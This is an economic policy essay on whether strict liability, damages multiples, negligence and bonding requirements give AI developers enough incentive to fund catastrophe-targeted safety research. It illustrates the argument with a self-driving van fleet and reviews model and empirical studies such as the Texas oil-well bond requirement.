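*Misaligned Agents* (2026) considers a remedy inside the firm. In its model, strong incentives lead a manager to put too many resources into work that the firm measures well, and stronger incentives for poorly measured work make the problem worse by encouraging gaming. The firm can reduce the distortion by choosing a different kind of manager. An AI company could likewise appoint a chief executive who cares about preventing disasters for its own sake. But a company that would pay only a tenth of a disaster's cost has little financial reason to look for such a person, and a court cannot choose one for it.

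Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to restrict the competing activity instead of rewarding the neglected one. An employer that cannot measure an employee's main work can forbid outside work during office hours. The limits on extreme risk that Chen and Hua compare with liability would work similarly.

### Research that does a little of both

Suppose the $1,500 programme still halves the risk of disaster but also prevents some ordinary accidents. The developer's gain from the programme is then proportional to L, so a high enough L makes it worth doing. L must also be low enough for the developer to deploy the AI. The next table gives the values of L that satisfy both conditions for the van.

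| Fall in ordinary losses | Multiples that produce research and deployment |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| 10% | None |
| 15% | About 6.7 to 7.1 |
| 20% | 5 to 7.5 |
| 30% | About 3.3 to 8.6 |
| 50% (general research) | 2 to 12 |

A range of workable multiples exists only once the programme prevents about one ordinary loss in seven. If it prevents 15% of ordinary losses, a court would need to choose the multiple almost exactly. At 20%, any multiple from five to seven and a half will work, which is much more realistic for a court that has to guess the probability of a disaster. So despite the negative result, liability can still be useful for research aimed mainly at extreme risk if that research also modestly improves ordinary safety.

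The table is more encouraging than the general case because the developer in it can only accept or refuse a single programme. If the developer could choose any budget, it would choose the wrong one unless the two percentages matched, though the error would be small if they were close.

### Negligence and damages that follow the developer's own risk

A negligence rule would give the developer a stronger incentive than strict liability does, but still not a strong enough one. Suppose a court decides that reasonable care includes the shutdown research. A developer that does the research then owes nothing after a disaster, so it saves its whole expected disaster payment of $1,000 a year, instead of the half it saves under strict liability. This is still less than the $1,500 cost of the research. The court can't make up the difference by punishing a developer that skips the research after ordinary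 accidents, because the shutdown system would not have prevented the cyclist's injury, so its absence did not cause it.

The causation requirement weakens the incentive further. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that a careless defendant may escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened anyway. The shutdown system would prevent only half of all disasters. If the developer could show which disasters the system would not have prevented, it would pay only for the others. Doing the research would then save it $500, the same as under strict liability, and negligence would lose its usual advantage over strict liability in motivating firms that cannot pay in full.

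A more promising change is to let L depend on the developer's own disaster risk, as Weil's formula does in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The shutdown research reduces the harm that nobody could compensate from $9,000 to $4,500 per van, so damages for hitting a cyclist fall from $1 million to $550,000. The developer's total expected bill falls from $11,000 to $6,000. This $5,000 saving equals society's, and the developer does the research and deploys the AI.

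So in the simplified model, the negative result holds only if damages for ordinary losses do not depend on what the developer has done about disasters.

Weil's approach requires a court to estimate how much the research lowered q, but the estimate might not have to be perfect. If an AI were worth $10,000 a year, the developer would deploy it with or without the research. Even if the court recognised only a quarter of the reduction in disaster risk, the research would save the developer $1,625, which is more than it costs. For the original van, the court would have to recognise almost 90% of the reduction, because otherwise the remaining overcharge would lead the developer to keep the human driver.

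Some targeted precautions may be fairly easy to examine. An expert could check that the shutdown system exists and test it on a simulated fleet failure. It would be much harder to say how likely such a failure was in the first place, or to value research that improves understanding of a danger. A court that could do all this would also know most of what it needs to decide whether the developer had been careless, so strict liability would lose its main advantage over negligence.

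### Limiting the size of a disaster

The shutdown system makes a disaster less likely. Other targeted research might make a disaster smaller, for example by containing a faulty software update before it reaches the whole fleet. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest's all-or-nothing result applies to research that makes a disaster smaller. The result is part of their comparison of four kinds of precaution under strict liability with ordinary compensation.

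| What the precaution reduces | Example | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of an accident | A pilot takes more care | Always too little |
| The size of the harm | A business makes less noise at night | The efficient amount if its assets reach a threshold, otherwise nothing |
| Both together | A motorist slows down | The efficient amount above a threshold, otherwise too little |
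| Each one separately | A shipowner buys navigation equipment and lifeboats | The efficient amount of both above a threshold. Below it, no lifeboats, and too little, enough or too much navigation equipment |

A firm will pay for a precaution that reduces the size of the harm but not its probability only if the firm's assets cover the remaining harm plus the
precaution's cost divided by the probability of an accident. Suppose a ship has a 1% chance of sinking and doing $10 million of harm, and lifeboats costing $20,000 would reduce the harm to $3 million. The threshold is $3 million plus $2 million ($20,000 divided by 1%), or $5 million. An owner with $4 million could pay for the smaller harm in full, yet would not buy the lifeboats, because the expected cost is $50,000 with them ($20,000 plus 1% of $3 million) and $40,000 without them (1% of $4 million).

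The shipowner may then spend too much on something else. Suppose better navigation equipment costs $18,000 and halves the chance of sinking. It isn't worth buying for a ship with lifeboats, since it would save only $15,000 of expected harm. The owner without lifeboats buys it, because halving the chance of losing $4 million saves an expected $20,000. The total cost to society is $68,000, compared with $50,000 for lifeboats alone. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) calls this a substitution effect and notes that it can occur even when the firm could have paid for the harm had it taken the right precautions.

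The AI developer that neglects the shutdown system and overspends on padding is rather like this shipowner, because both choose the precaution that lowers their own bill over the one that does more for other people. But the shipowner's extra spending makes the disaster less likely, while the padding has no effect on disasters. The shipowner also overspends under ordinary compensation, because it left out the lifeboats, whereas the van developer has the right incentive to prevent ordinary losses when L equals h and overspends only when the law raises L to make up for the disaster.

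The shutdown system belongs in the first row of the table, with the pilot, because the developer always gets some reward for lowering q, though too little. Research on containing a faulty update belongs with the lifeboats, and a damages multiple can be especially harmful there. Suppose the developer could limit a faulty update to one van in a hundred, reducing the harm from $10 billion to $100 million. With ordinary compensation, this would save the developer $900 per van per year, because it would pay $100 million instead of losing $1 billion. If a court applied the multiple of ten to the smaller event, the developer would owe $1 billion, and containment would save it nothing.

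Dari Mattiacci and de Geest warn that punitive damages can have this effect. Such damages can help when a firm controls only the probability of an accident, but they give it less reason to keep the harm small enough to pay for. A court that multiplies damages would therefore need to do so only for ordinary accidents, and charge a developer only for the actual harm when it had contained a disaster. A contained disaster that consists of a few dozen collisions on one morning may be hard to distinguish from ordinary accidents.

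A firm that cannot pay in full might spend too much on safety for one other reason. If it pays for precautions out of the same assets that would go to victims, it spends money that it would have lost anyway in a disaster. This subsidy is very small for the van developer. A fleet of 10,000 vans would have a 0.5% yearly chance of disaster after the shutdown research, so the research would lower the expected payment to victims by a further $7.50 per van, while the developer's reward for the research falls short of its cost by $1,000.

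## Models with competition, users and supply chains

The van example has a single developer whose customers understand the product and pay its full value. Real developers compete with each other and don't know what each customer would pay. Their customers include people who stop watching the road, professionals who may not check the output, and companies that build their own products on the AI. Economists have modelled all of these situations, but most of the models leave out disasters, so this work mainly tests Chen and Hua's finding that one damages rule is enough for general research.

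### A developer with market power

In *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), Langlais and Li study a monopolist whose robots run by themselves in some situations and need a human driver in others. Research and development (R&D) lets the robots run by themselves more often. Strangers can be hurt in both kinds of situation. The maker can prevent accidents through maintenance when a robot runs by itself, and the user can prevent them by being careful when driving.

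Strict liability and negligence both produce efficient maintenance and care in this model. Under either rule, however, the monopolist may do too much R&D or too little. A user of type v, a number between 0 and 1, gets a benefit of v from driving the robot and a benefit of 1 from letting it run itself, so autonomy is worth 1 − v to that user. The returns to R&D are then

society's return = efficient number of robots × (1 − average v of users + accident costs saved)

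monopolist's return = number it sells × (1 − lowest v among buyers + liability costs saved)

The monopolist charges everyone the same price, so it considers only its least keen buyer, the one with the lowest v. That buyer gains the most from autonomy, which encourages R&D. But a monopolist under strict liability sells too few robots, which discourages R&D. If users' values of v are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and strict liability applies to everyone, then for any given amount of R&D, the monopolist sells half the efficient number of robots and gains half as much as society from further R&D. With other mixes of users, it could do too much R&D.

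In Langlais and Li's model, efficient R&D requires strict liability for both the maker and the users, a regulator that sets output at the efficient level, and a maker that charges each buyer exactly what the robot is worth to that buyer. The van example also assumed that the developer could charge the AI's full value. If the maker faces only negligence while users face strict liability, the maker does too much R&D even if the other two conditions hold, because each task that moves from the user to the robot removes accident costs that the user would have paid.

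Langlais and Li (2025), in *Which Liability Laws for Robots?*, also find that how the rules rank on output and autonomy depends on market size, and that using strict liability everywhere never ranks first. This is weaker evidence against strict liability than it sounds, because more autonomy isn't always better for society.

### Users who stop paying attention

Obidzinski and Oytana study a monopolist that sells a partly autonomous system to users who become less attentive as the system does more. Only some users are aware of this. In their numerical example, stepping in costs the user 40 each time. Without the AI, the user always has to act and causes expected harm of 10. With a low-autonomy system, the user has to step in 60% of the time, with harm of 20 each time. With a high-autonomy system, the user has to step in 20% of the time, with harm of 30 each time. The low-autonomy system costs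 5 to develop and the high-autonomy system costs 25.

A quarter of users are unaware that their attention slips. The table shows the manufacturer's main options on these numbers.

| Who is liable | System | Price | Buyers | Manufacturer's profit | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Low autonomy | 14 | Everyone | 9 | 41 |
| User | High autonomy | 32 | Everyone | 7 | 39 |
| Manufacturer | Low autonomy | 16 | Everyone | −1 | 41 |
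| Manufacturer | High autonomy | 32 | Everyone | 1 | 39 |
| Manufacturer | High autonomy | 42 | Aware users only | 2 | 48 |
| Manufacturer | Low autonomy | 26 | Aware users only | 5.5 | 44.5 |

In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, when users are liable, the manufacturer chooses low autonomy, although high autonomy would be better for society. Making the manufacturer liable leads it to choose high autonomy, as long as it sells to everyone. But aware users will pay extra to escape liability, so the manufacturer can earn more by raising the price and selling only to them. Obidzinski and Oytana conclude that manufacturer liability can raise investment in autonomy but slow adoption.

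Their example is less favourable to manufacturer liability than they suggest. They consider the higher price only for the high-autonomy system, but selling the low-autonomy system at a price of 26 is more profitable. Manufacturer liability then leaves autonomy unchanged, a quarter of users go without the AI, and the cost to society rises from 41 to 44.5.

In an extension, all users know their limits and can make an effort to be more attentive. The best rule then puts no liability on the manufacturer, because users will pay more for a system that lowers their own liability. This result requires users who can pay for the harm, so it has little relevance to disasters.

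### Liability for the developer or the professional

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) studies who should pay when a professional, such as a doctor, relies on a confident but false answer from an AI. The developer decides how much to spend on accuracy. The doctor decides whether to buy the AI, whether to check its answer, and whether to go ahead with a risky treatment.

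If the doctor is liable, the doctor checks and treats patients efficiently, but the developer spends nothing on accuracy. The developer doesn't pay for mistakes, and buyers won't pay more for a more accurate AI because they can't see how accurate it is. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the doctor has less reason to be careful. De Chiara and colleagues find that liability for the doctor can be the better rule only when it leads the doctor to check. Once the AI is so accurate that checking isn't worthwhile, liability for the developer is better, so the best rule may change as AI improves.

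Checking also reduces the developer's incentive. Let q be the chance that the treatment would be harmful, H the harm to the patient, and m the share of false answers that checking catches. An AI that is hallucinating is still right half the time by luck, so the liable developer's reward for extra accuracy is

qH/2 if the doctor does not check

(1 − m)qH/2 if the doctor checks

With the values from De Chiara and colleagues' illustration (q = 0.3, H = 20, m = 0.8), the reward falls from 3 to 0.6. Some of this fall is efficient, since mistakes matter less when someone catches them. But the developer ignores what accuracy is worth to the doctor, so better checking can lead it to invest too little.

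These results depend on buyers being unable to see the product's accuracy. If they could see it, making only the doctor liable would be fully efficient, because the developer could charge for every improvement. Buyers are unlikely to see the quality of research on disasters, which might never affect the product's everyday performance.

### A provider and the firms that build on it

Many companies sell products that run on another company's AI model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that use it, such as travel agencies with a customer service chatbot. A chatbot that gives bad advice about cancelling a booking costs the agency money. The provider loses nothing directly, but it can charge higher fees for a safer model.

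The provider's safety work helps every agency, while an agency's own work helps only itself. Each agency bargains with the provider over its fee, and the provider gets only part of what the agency gains. If agencies pay by subscription and still do some safety work themselves, the provider's safety work as a fraction of the amount that would maximise the whole industry's profit is

φ^(1/(1 − ρ))

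Here φ is the provider's bargaining power and ρ measures how well its safety data carries over to the agencies' tasks. If both are one half, the provider does about a quarter of the work it should. In this case each agency makes up the shortfall, so the chatbots may be no less safe, but the industry spends more on safety. When the best plan is instead for the provider to do all the work, its underinvestment can make the chatbots less safe.

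In Tsoy's model, when part of the agencies' existing liability moves to the provider, the provider passes its new costs on through its fees, and everyone's safety spending stays the same. De Chiara and colleagues reach a different result because buyers in their model cannot see what the developer has done. The division of liability matters when something prevents prices from reflecting safety, such as hidden accuracy, users who misjudge their own attention, or a party that cannot pay.

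Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk, for which inability to pay is the main problem. Spreading liability more widely raises the total that victims can collect, but often not by much. In a $10 billion disaster, if 10,000 van users could each pay $50,000, they would add $500 million to the developer's $1 billion.

### Research that rivals can copy

In Tsoy's model, the provider can charge the firms that benefit from its work. But a developer gets nothing from rivals that copy its safety research, so it may do too little of that research even if it can pay for all the harm it causes.

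Suppose four developers each run 10,000 vans and can pay for every accident and disaster in full. Each van causes $11,000 of expected harm a year. A research programme costing $150 million a year would halve that harm, and anyone could use the results. The AI is worth $15,000 a year to each user, so all four developers deploy it with or without the research.

The research would save each developer $55 million a year, or $220 million in total. Society should pay for it, but no single developer will, because the other three would receive three-quarters of the benefit. Higher damages are a poor solution. Damages would have to be nearly three times the actual harm to make the programme worth $150 million to one developer, and at that level the developer would do better to go back to human drivers.

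The problem is worse for targeted research. The developer in the original example received only a tenth of the benefit of the shutdown research. If three equally large rivals can copy it, the developer receives a tenth of a quarter of the benefit, or 2.5%. Pooled liability, which makes rivals share the cost of one another's disasters, could give them a reason to fund such research together.

Competition can increase the total amount of some safety research. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, study firms that divide a fixed budget between developing a product and finding out whether it is harmful. When firms compete for a winner-takes-all market, each does less of this research than a monopolist would, but more firms do it. For example, if a monopolist had a 10% chance of finding the harm and three rivals each had an independent 5% chance, at least one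 rival would find it about 14% of the time. The total rises when chance largely decides who leads the market, because a firm then risks less by diverting money from development. If the best-funded product reliably wins, competition reduces the total.

### Racing to deploy

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyses two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. The winner takes a prize V after spending I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and otherwise both players lose D. If the loser gets none of the prize, the payoffs are

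leader = πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = −(1 − π)D

A player's expected loss from a disaster is the same whether it leads or follows, so that loss doesn't affect its choice. Each player wants to lead whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose deployment costs $10 billion, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each player $200 billion. A player will deploy once the prize exceeds $12.5 billion, but the leader doesn't expect to break even until the prize reaches $62.5 billion, and the two players together don't until it reaches $112.5 billion. Tan calls the range from $12.5 billion to $62.5 billion the "suicide region" because players deploy there even though they expect a loss.

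Liability can close this gap if the leader must pay 2D after a disaster, which is $400 billion here and covers both players' losses. The payment has to include the leader's own loss because that loss does not otherwise deter it, since it would suffer the same loss if its rival deployed. Tan accepts that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin, but smaller amounts also help. Liability of $100 billion would raise the deployment threshold from $12.5 billion to $37.5 billion. Guaranteeing the loser about 44% of the prize would raise it all the way to $112.5 billion without any liability.

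Tan proposes collecting the money before deployment and keeping it if the developer deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. A developer certain to lose its deposit would need to put up only $80 billion in this example, which is the expected harm to both players and much less than the formula requires. But somebody would have to decide which systems deserve a certificate, so this is closer to regulation than to liability.

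The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one player holds back, the other will immediately deploy an equally dangerous system. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in their model that cooperation can be stable when players choose before the race starts, provided the disaster is bad enough relative to the advantage of being first. Tan's social threshold is also a low bar, since it compares deploying now only with never deploying. Waiting another year for more safety research might be better than either.

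*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares different speeds. Three AI companies each decide how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three, and arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. The figures below describe an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts. The racing row is the starting point, which Gan takes mostly from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and the model produces the other rows.

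| Case in Gan's model | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each company counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three companies | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The second row is the closest to liability, since it resembles a rule that makes each company pay for the value it puts at risk at the other two companies. The probability of catastrophe falls by more than half but stays far above 6%, because a company can still gain by taking the prize from a rival, even after paying for this harm. Gan leaves out the public's losses. Liability for those losses would slow the companies further if they could pay.

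Racing also cancels some of the benefit of safety research. Gan fixes safety research at 5% of computing power. If every company raises that share to 25%, the probability of catastrophe under racing falls only to 53.6%, partly because the companies respond by speeding up. Under a common rule, the probability with the same increase is 4.1%. So if liability led racing developers to do more safety research, they might offset part of the safety gain by going faster.

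Copying has the opposite effect on capability research. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model all three would slow to the pace of the common rule. The free-riding that makes companies do too little safety research would then hold back the dangerous research too. Gan cautions that in practice companies publish late and keep some findings private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

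### What survives of the two results

None of these papers compares general with targeted research, so the table applies their mechanisms to the van example. The negative result for targeted research is more robust than the positive result for general research. It requires only that the developer cannot pay for a disaster, and none of these changes gives the developer enough to lose. The positive result also requires the developer to capture exactly the full value of its product and research.

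| Change | One damages rule for general research | Liability for targeted research |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | Corrects the payment for harm, but pricing can still lead to too much or too little research | Still too weak, and higher damages also reduce sales that may already be too low |
| Inattentive users | Can encourage investment, but higher prices may drive users away | Still too weak |
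| Hidden accuracy | Works in part if the developer pays, but gives it no incentive if only the user pays | Still too weak, and buyers won't pay for research they cannot see |
| Provider and downstream firms | Works in part, because bargaining gives the provider only some of the gain | Still too weak if neither side can pay for a disaster |
| Research that rivals can copy | Too weak even when every developer can pay in full | Weaker still, at 2.5% of the benefit in the example with four developers |
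| Racing | Too weak if damages only equal the harm, because developers also gain by beating rivals | Weaker still, because even a developer's own losses may not deter it |

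## Experiments and industry data on how firms respond to liability

The models assume that liability changes what firms research and that firms neglect harm they could never pay for. Economists have tested both assumptions in other industries, mostly by comparing firms before and after a change in their liability. There is fairly strong evidence that firms neglect harm they can't pay for, but the evidence that liability changes research is more mixed. Nearly all the losses studied are much smaller than those from an AI disaster.

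### Liability costs and research budgets

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, studied US manufacturing firms. According to Galasso and Luo, the study used data on large firms in several industries between 1980 and 1984 and measured liability by the firms' expected spending on product liability insurance. At the sample average, liability costs raised R&D intensity (usually research spending divided by sales) by 15%. A firm that would otherwise have spent 2% of its sales on research would therefore have spent 2.3%.

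At very high liability costs the relationship reversed, and more liability went with less research. The same happens in the van model, where higher damages first make the general research worthwhile and eventually make the developer return to human drivers. So a fall in research at high liability costs doesn't prove that the costs were too high, because some products aren't worth selling once their makers pay for the harm.

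Viscusi and Moore have only indirect evidence that the extra research made products safer. Liability costs were more strongly linked to research on products than to research on manufacturing processes. This makes sense if firms were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits, since claims about defective designs were becoming more prominent. But the firms differ in many ways, and makers of complicated and dangerous products may pay a lot for insurance and also do a lot of research for unrelated reasons.

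Galasso and Luo avoid some of this difficulty by studying changes in state law. Between 1985 and 2005, some US states capped the damages that patients could win from doctors for losses such as pain and suffering. On average, medical device patenting fell by 15% after a state introduced a cap. The fall was largest in the fields of medicine where malpractice claims were most likely. Galasso and Luo argue that doctors with less to fear from lawsuits had less use for devices that help prevent mistakes, such as monitors and diagnostic equipment. The caps did not seem to affect patents of the highest or lowest quality, so the loss to society was probably smaller, in proportion, than the fall in patenting.

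In this case the liability fell on the users of the technology, and its makers still responded. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, AI developers do not respond this way, because buyers cannot see how accurate the product is. Both can be right, because a hospital can find out fairly easily whether a monitor works, but a van owner has no practical way to judge how well a developer has protected the fleet against a disaster.

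### Suppliers that left the implant market

Vitek, a leading American producer of jaw implants in the 1980s, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its products. Patients then filed more than 600 lawsuits in 44 states against DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had received a few thousand dollars in revenue from these implants. DuPont eventually won all the lawsuits, but this took ten years and cost over $40 million.

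DuPont stopped selling materials for all permanent implants, and several other large suppliers also left the market. In a survey commissioned by an industry association at the time, about 60% of polymer suppliers were unwilling to supply implant makers, citing fear of product liability suits as their main reason. The rest demanded that buyers cover any legal losses and prove in advance that they could afford to.

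Galasso and Luo measured the effect on innovation by comparing implants with other medical devices, whose suppliers had not changed their policies. Patenting in the two groups had grown in parallel before 1990. As they report in Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, implant patenting after 1990 was about 35% lower than if it had kept pace with the other devices. Applications to sell new implants also fell sharply. The study excluded the types of implant involved in the lawsuits, so the fall does not just reflect firms abandoning products that had failed.

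The 35% effect is large, but suppliers were reacting to legal costs and the risk of losing, which the van model leaves out. They were not reacting to damages, since DuPont paid none. The study also counts all implant patents, so it cannot show whether safety research fell more or less than other research.

The case also shows a practical difficulty with firms that cannot pay. Once Vitek was bankrupt, its victims looked for a richer company to sue. Hay and Spier, whose theoretical work Brookings summarises, argue that a supplier should cover what an insolvent producer cannot pay if the supplier can efficiently manage the risk, for instance by charging unsafe producers more. DuPont sold general-purpose materials to many industries and couldn't easily tell which implants were safe. Implants were also such a small part of its business that leaving the market was easier than finding out. A company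 that sells sensors to the van developer might also stop supplying it, especially if damages were ten times the harm. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from liability, provided they take no part in designing, making, testing or distributing the implants.

### Safety research without liability

Factors other than liability can also move research towards safety. In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during computed tomography (CT) brain scans. The *New York Times* published more than 20 articles on this and similar accidents over the next two years. Hospitals had caused most of the errors by misconfiguring the scanners, and the courts cleared the manufacturers.

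The manufacturers did much more safety research anyway. The average number of patent applications on radiation safety more than doubled between 2005–09 and 2010–15, relative to patents on other aspects of the technology. Galasso and Luo attribute the increase to demand. Before the accidents, doctors mainly wanted better images, faster scans and new uses, but afterwards they would accept a slower scanner if it used less radiation.

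This is better evidence about the direction of research than the manufacturing data or the implant study, because it compares safety patents with other patents on the same kind of machine. The manufacturers' changes resemble both targeted and general research. They added alerts for doses above a set threshold, which, like the shutdown system for the vans, do nothing in ordinary use. They also revived an old method of reconstructing images that lowers the dose in ordinary scans, by up to 80–90% in some uses, which is closer to general research.

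The largest manufacturers introduced low-dose products faster and applied for more safety patents. The model with four van developers predicts this, because a firm with a larger market share keeps more of the benefit of its research.

Publicity worked here because the harm had already happened and hospitals could see it. An AI developer's customers can't learn about a disaster this way until one occurs. A smaller failure might have the same effect if it clearly came from a fault that could also cause a disaster. But the people at risk would often be strangers to the customers, like the cyclist, and customers may not pay much to protect them.

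### Moving hazardous work to small firms

A company can reduce its potential liability by buying its most dangerous work from a small firm with few assets instead of doing that work itself. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied this for occupational diseases that appear long after workers are exposed to a hazard. The damages from these diseases are large, and the delay gives a company time to arrange its affairs so that it never pays them.

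Ringleb and Wiggins used a regression analysis of small firms that entered the US economy between 1967 and 1980 to study how firms respond to liability. In a book chapter, they link a change in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors. They suggest that divesting risky activities into small corporations may be a significant problem.

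The number of new small firms is only an indirect measure of divestiture, because small firms enter an industry for many reasons besides taking over work from a large company. The data are also about 50 years old.

Still, the incentive to transfer operations to a separate company would be particularly strong under a damages multiple. For the fleet of 10,000 vans, damages of ten times the harm come to $100 million a year, compared with $10 million for ordinary compensation. If the developer transferred the fleet to a separate company with only $20 million to pay claims, that company could pay ordinary compensation in full but only a fifth of the higher damages. The transfer would therefore save the developer up to $80 million in the first year. The rule that makes general research efficient also gives developers a strong reason to avoid it, unless the law makes the parent company pay as well.

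### Parent companies and toxic emissions

The next study tests what happens when the law makes parent companies pay less. Under the US Superfund law, the Environmental Protection Agency can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. The average cleanup costs $43 million, but some cost far more. The agency claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction of each claim.

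When a subsidiary cannot pay, the agency may try to collect from its parent company. Before 1998, some federal appeals courts held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or merely had the ability to, while others used a narrower test. That year, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent is liable as an operator only if it directly operated the polluting facility. The decision gave parents more protection in regions that had used the broader test and changed little elsewhere.

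Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups of regions. Their sample has 6,953 parent companies, which average 2.8 subsidiary plants each. They compared plants with the same parent and plants using the same chemicals, so the results shouldn't simply reflect differences between companies or industries. In the five years after the decision, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by 5–9% relative to the others.

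Higher output does not explain the increase, because neither production nor employment changed noticeably. Instead, the plants invested less in preventing pollution. They cut back on changes to the production process, such as modifying equipment, by 15–17%, but not on changes to operating practices, such as better record keeping.

In Akey and Appel's data, the precaution that fell was new equipment, which is durable, like AI safety research. Record keeping is more like everyday care. The resemblance between equipment and research is limited, though, because a plant can usually buy equipment that already exists, while a developer may not know whether its research will work.

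In theory, a parent's liability matters only if the subsidiary can't pay. Consistent with this, Akey and Appel find that the extra pollution came mainly from less solvent subsidiaries. Parents that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities also account for more of it, as do companies whose executives earned more when the share price was volatile. The 5–9% average includes many healthy subsidiaries, so it understates the effect on judgment-proof firms.

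Studies disagree on the broader question of whether firms near insolvency take more risks. Akey and Appel list several that find this and several that do not, including work by Gilje and by Gormley and Matsa. A firm in trouble may gamble because its creditors would bear the losses, or its managers may become more careful to keep their jobs.

### Making Texas oil firms able to pay

Texas provides the opposite test because its law made firms more able to pay. When an oil well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it to prevent leaks. A small firm could instead go bankrupt and leave the well to the state. In June 2001 Texas passed a law that required drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets, according to *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019). This insurance was usually a bond, a third party's promise to pay up to a fixed amount if the firm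 does not. Insurers charged more to firms with weak finances or poor safety records.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) measures the effects of the state's bond requirement by comparing firms that already had a bond with similar firms that did not need one yet. Each firm had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator had assigned the renewal months, so firms couldn't choose their dates.

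Four-fifths of the 8,235 producers had revenue of about $1 million a year or less, while the largest had $2.3 billion. The table uses figures from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* to show the percentage of firms in each size group that left the industry. Each year runs from March to February.

| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002 (bonds required) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
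| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

More than a quarter of the smallest firms left in the year the requirement took effect, while the largest firms left at their usual rate. Among the smallest three-fifths of firms, 15.6% of sites passed to other operators that year, compared with 9.0% in the surrounding years. For their most productive sites, the figures were 12.8% and 3.9%. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower suggests that this production may have cost society more than it was worth.

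Departing firms abandoned about 16 wells a month before the requirement and about three a month after it. Relative to the number of sites the firms had operated, abandoned wells fell by 65% overall and by 76% among the smallest four-fifths of firms. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 24%. The American Economic Association notes that small drillers' violations declined noticeably while large drillers' hardly changed. This is what one would expect if small firms had been ignoring costs they could not pay.

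The closest evidence on rare and serious accidents concerns blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well. Blowouts per active drilling rig fell by 69%. The estimated fall was 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison.

This result is less secure than the others. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so the figures are for the whole state, and it isn't clear that formerly judgment-proof firms caused the improvement. The comparison also starts in June 2001, nine months before any firm had to comply. Firms may have improved early to get cheaper bonds, but something else could have changed in the same period. Boomhower checked the other oil and gas rules that Texas introduced in 2001 and 2002 and found them mainly procedural.

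In the van model, the requirement corresponds to raising W, the amount the developer can pay, rather than the damages for an ordinary loss. The Texas firms responded partly by operating more safely and partly by leaving dangerous work to others, which for the van developer would mean going back to human drivers. Research contributed little to the improvement in safety, since drillers already know how to plug a well. It is also uncertain how much of the improvement came from the insurers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes cases in which insurers made their customers safer and others in which they charged too little for risk or helped customers hide information.

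The requirement did not make firms pay in full either. Bonds covered only a sixth of the state's well cleanup costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that nearly 8,900 of more than 150,000 inactive wells still have no owner, and that at least eight have burst with brine since October 2024. The shortfall was even larger on federal land, where the average bond in 2019 was $2,122 per well, or 3% of the estimated $71,000 cleanup cost, according to an official finding cited by Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026).

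Governments also come under pressure to keep bonds low. Supporters of a 2003 bill to loosen the Texas rule said many small producers could not get bonds at a reasonable price, according to the Texas House Research Organization. In 2026 Taxpayers for Common Sense objected to a proposed federal rule that would return the minimum bond for a single lease to $10,000, the level set in 1960. If governments find it hard to make firms cover a predictable cost of $71,000, they will find it much harder to make firms cover a disaster that has never happened.

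### A laboratory market for AI devices

In industry data, it is hard to separate the effects of liability from those of reputation, regulation and the price of oil, but an experimenter can change the liability rule and keep everything else the same. Boun My, Jacob and Lefebvre did this in *AI devices and liability* (2024) for a device that can cause accidents. In their experiment, a scientist provides the AI, a producer makes the device, and a consumer decides whether to buy it. If the device is only partly autonomous, the consumer can also take steps to control the risk.

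Boun My and colleagues compared different ways of dividing liability among the scientist, the producer and the consumer. Making the scientist and the producer liable reduced their misbehaviour. Consumers who were liable did more to control a partly autonomous device. They could not control a fully autonomous device, and liability made them less willing to buy one.

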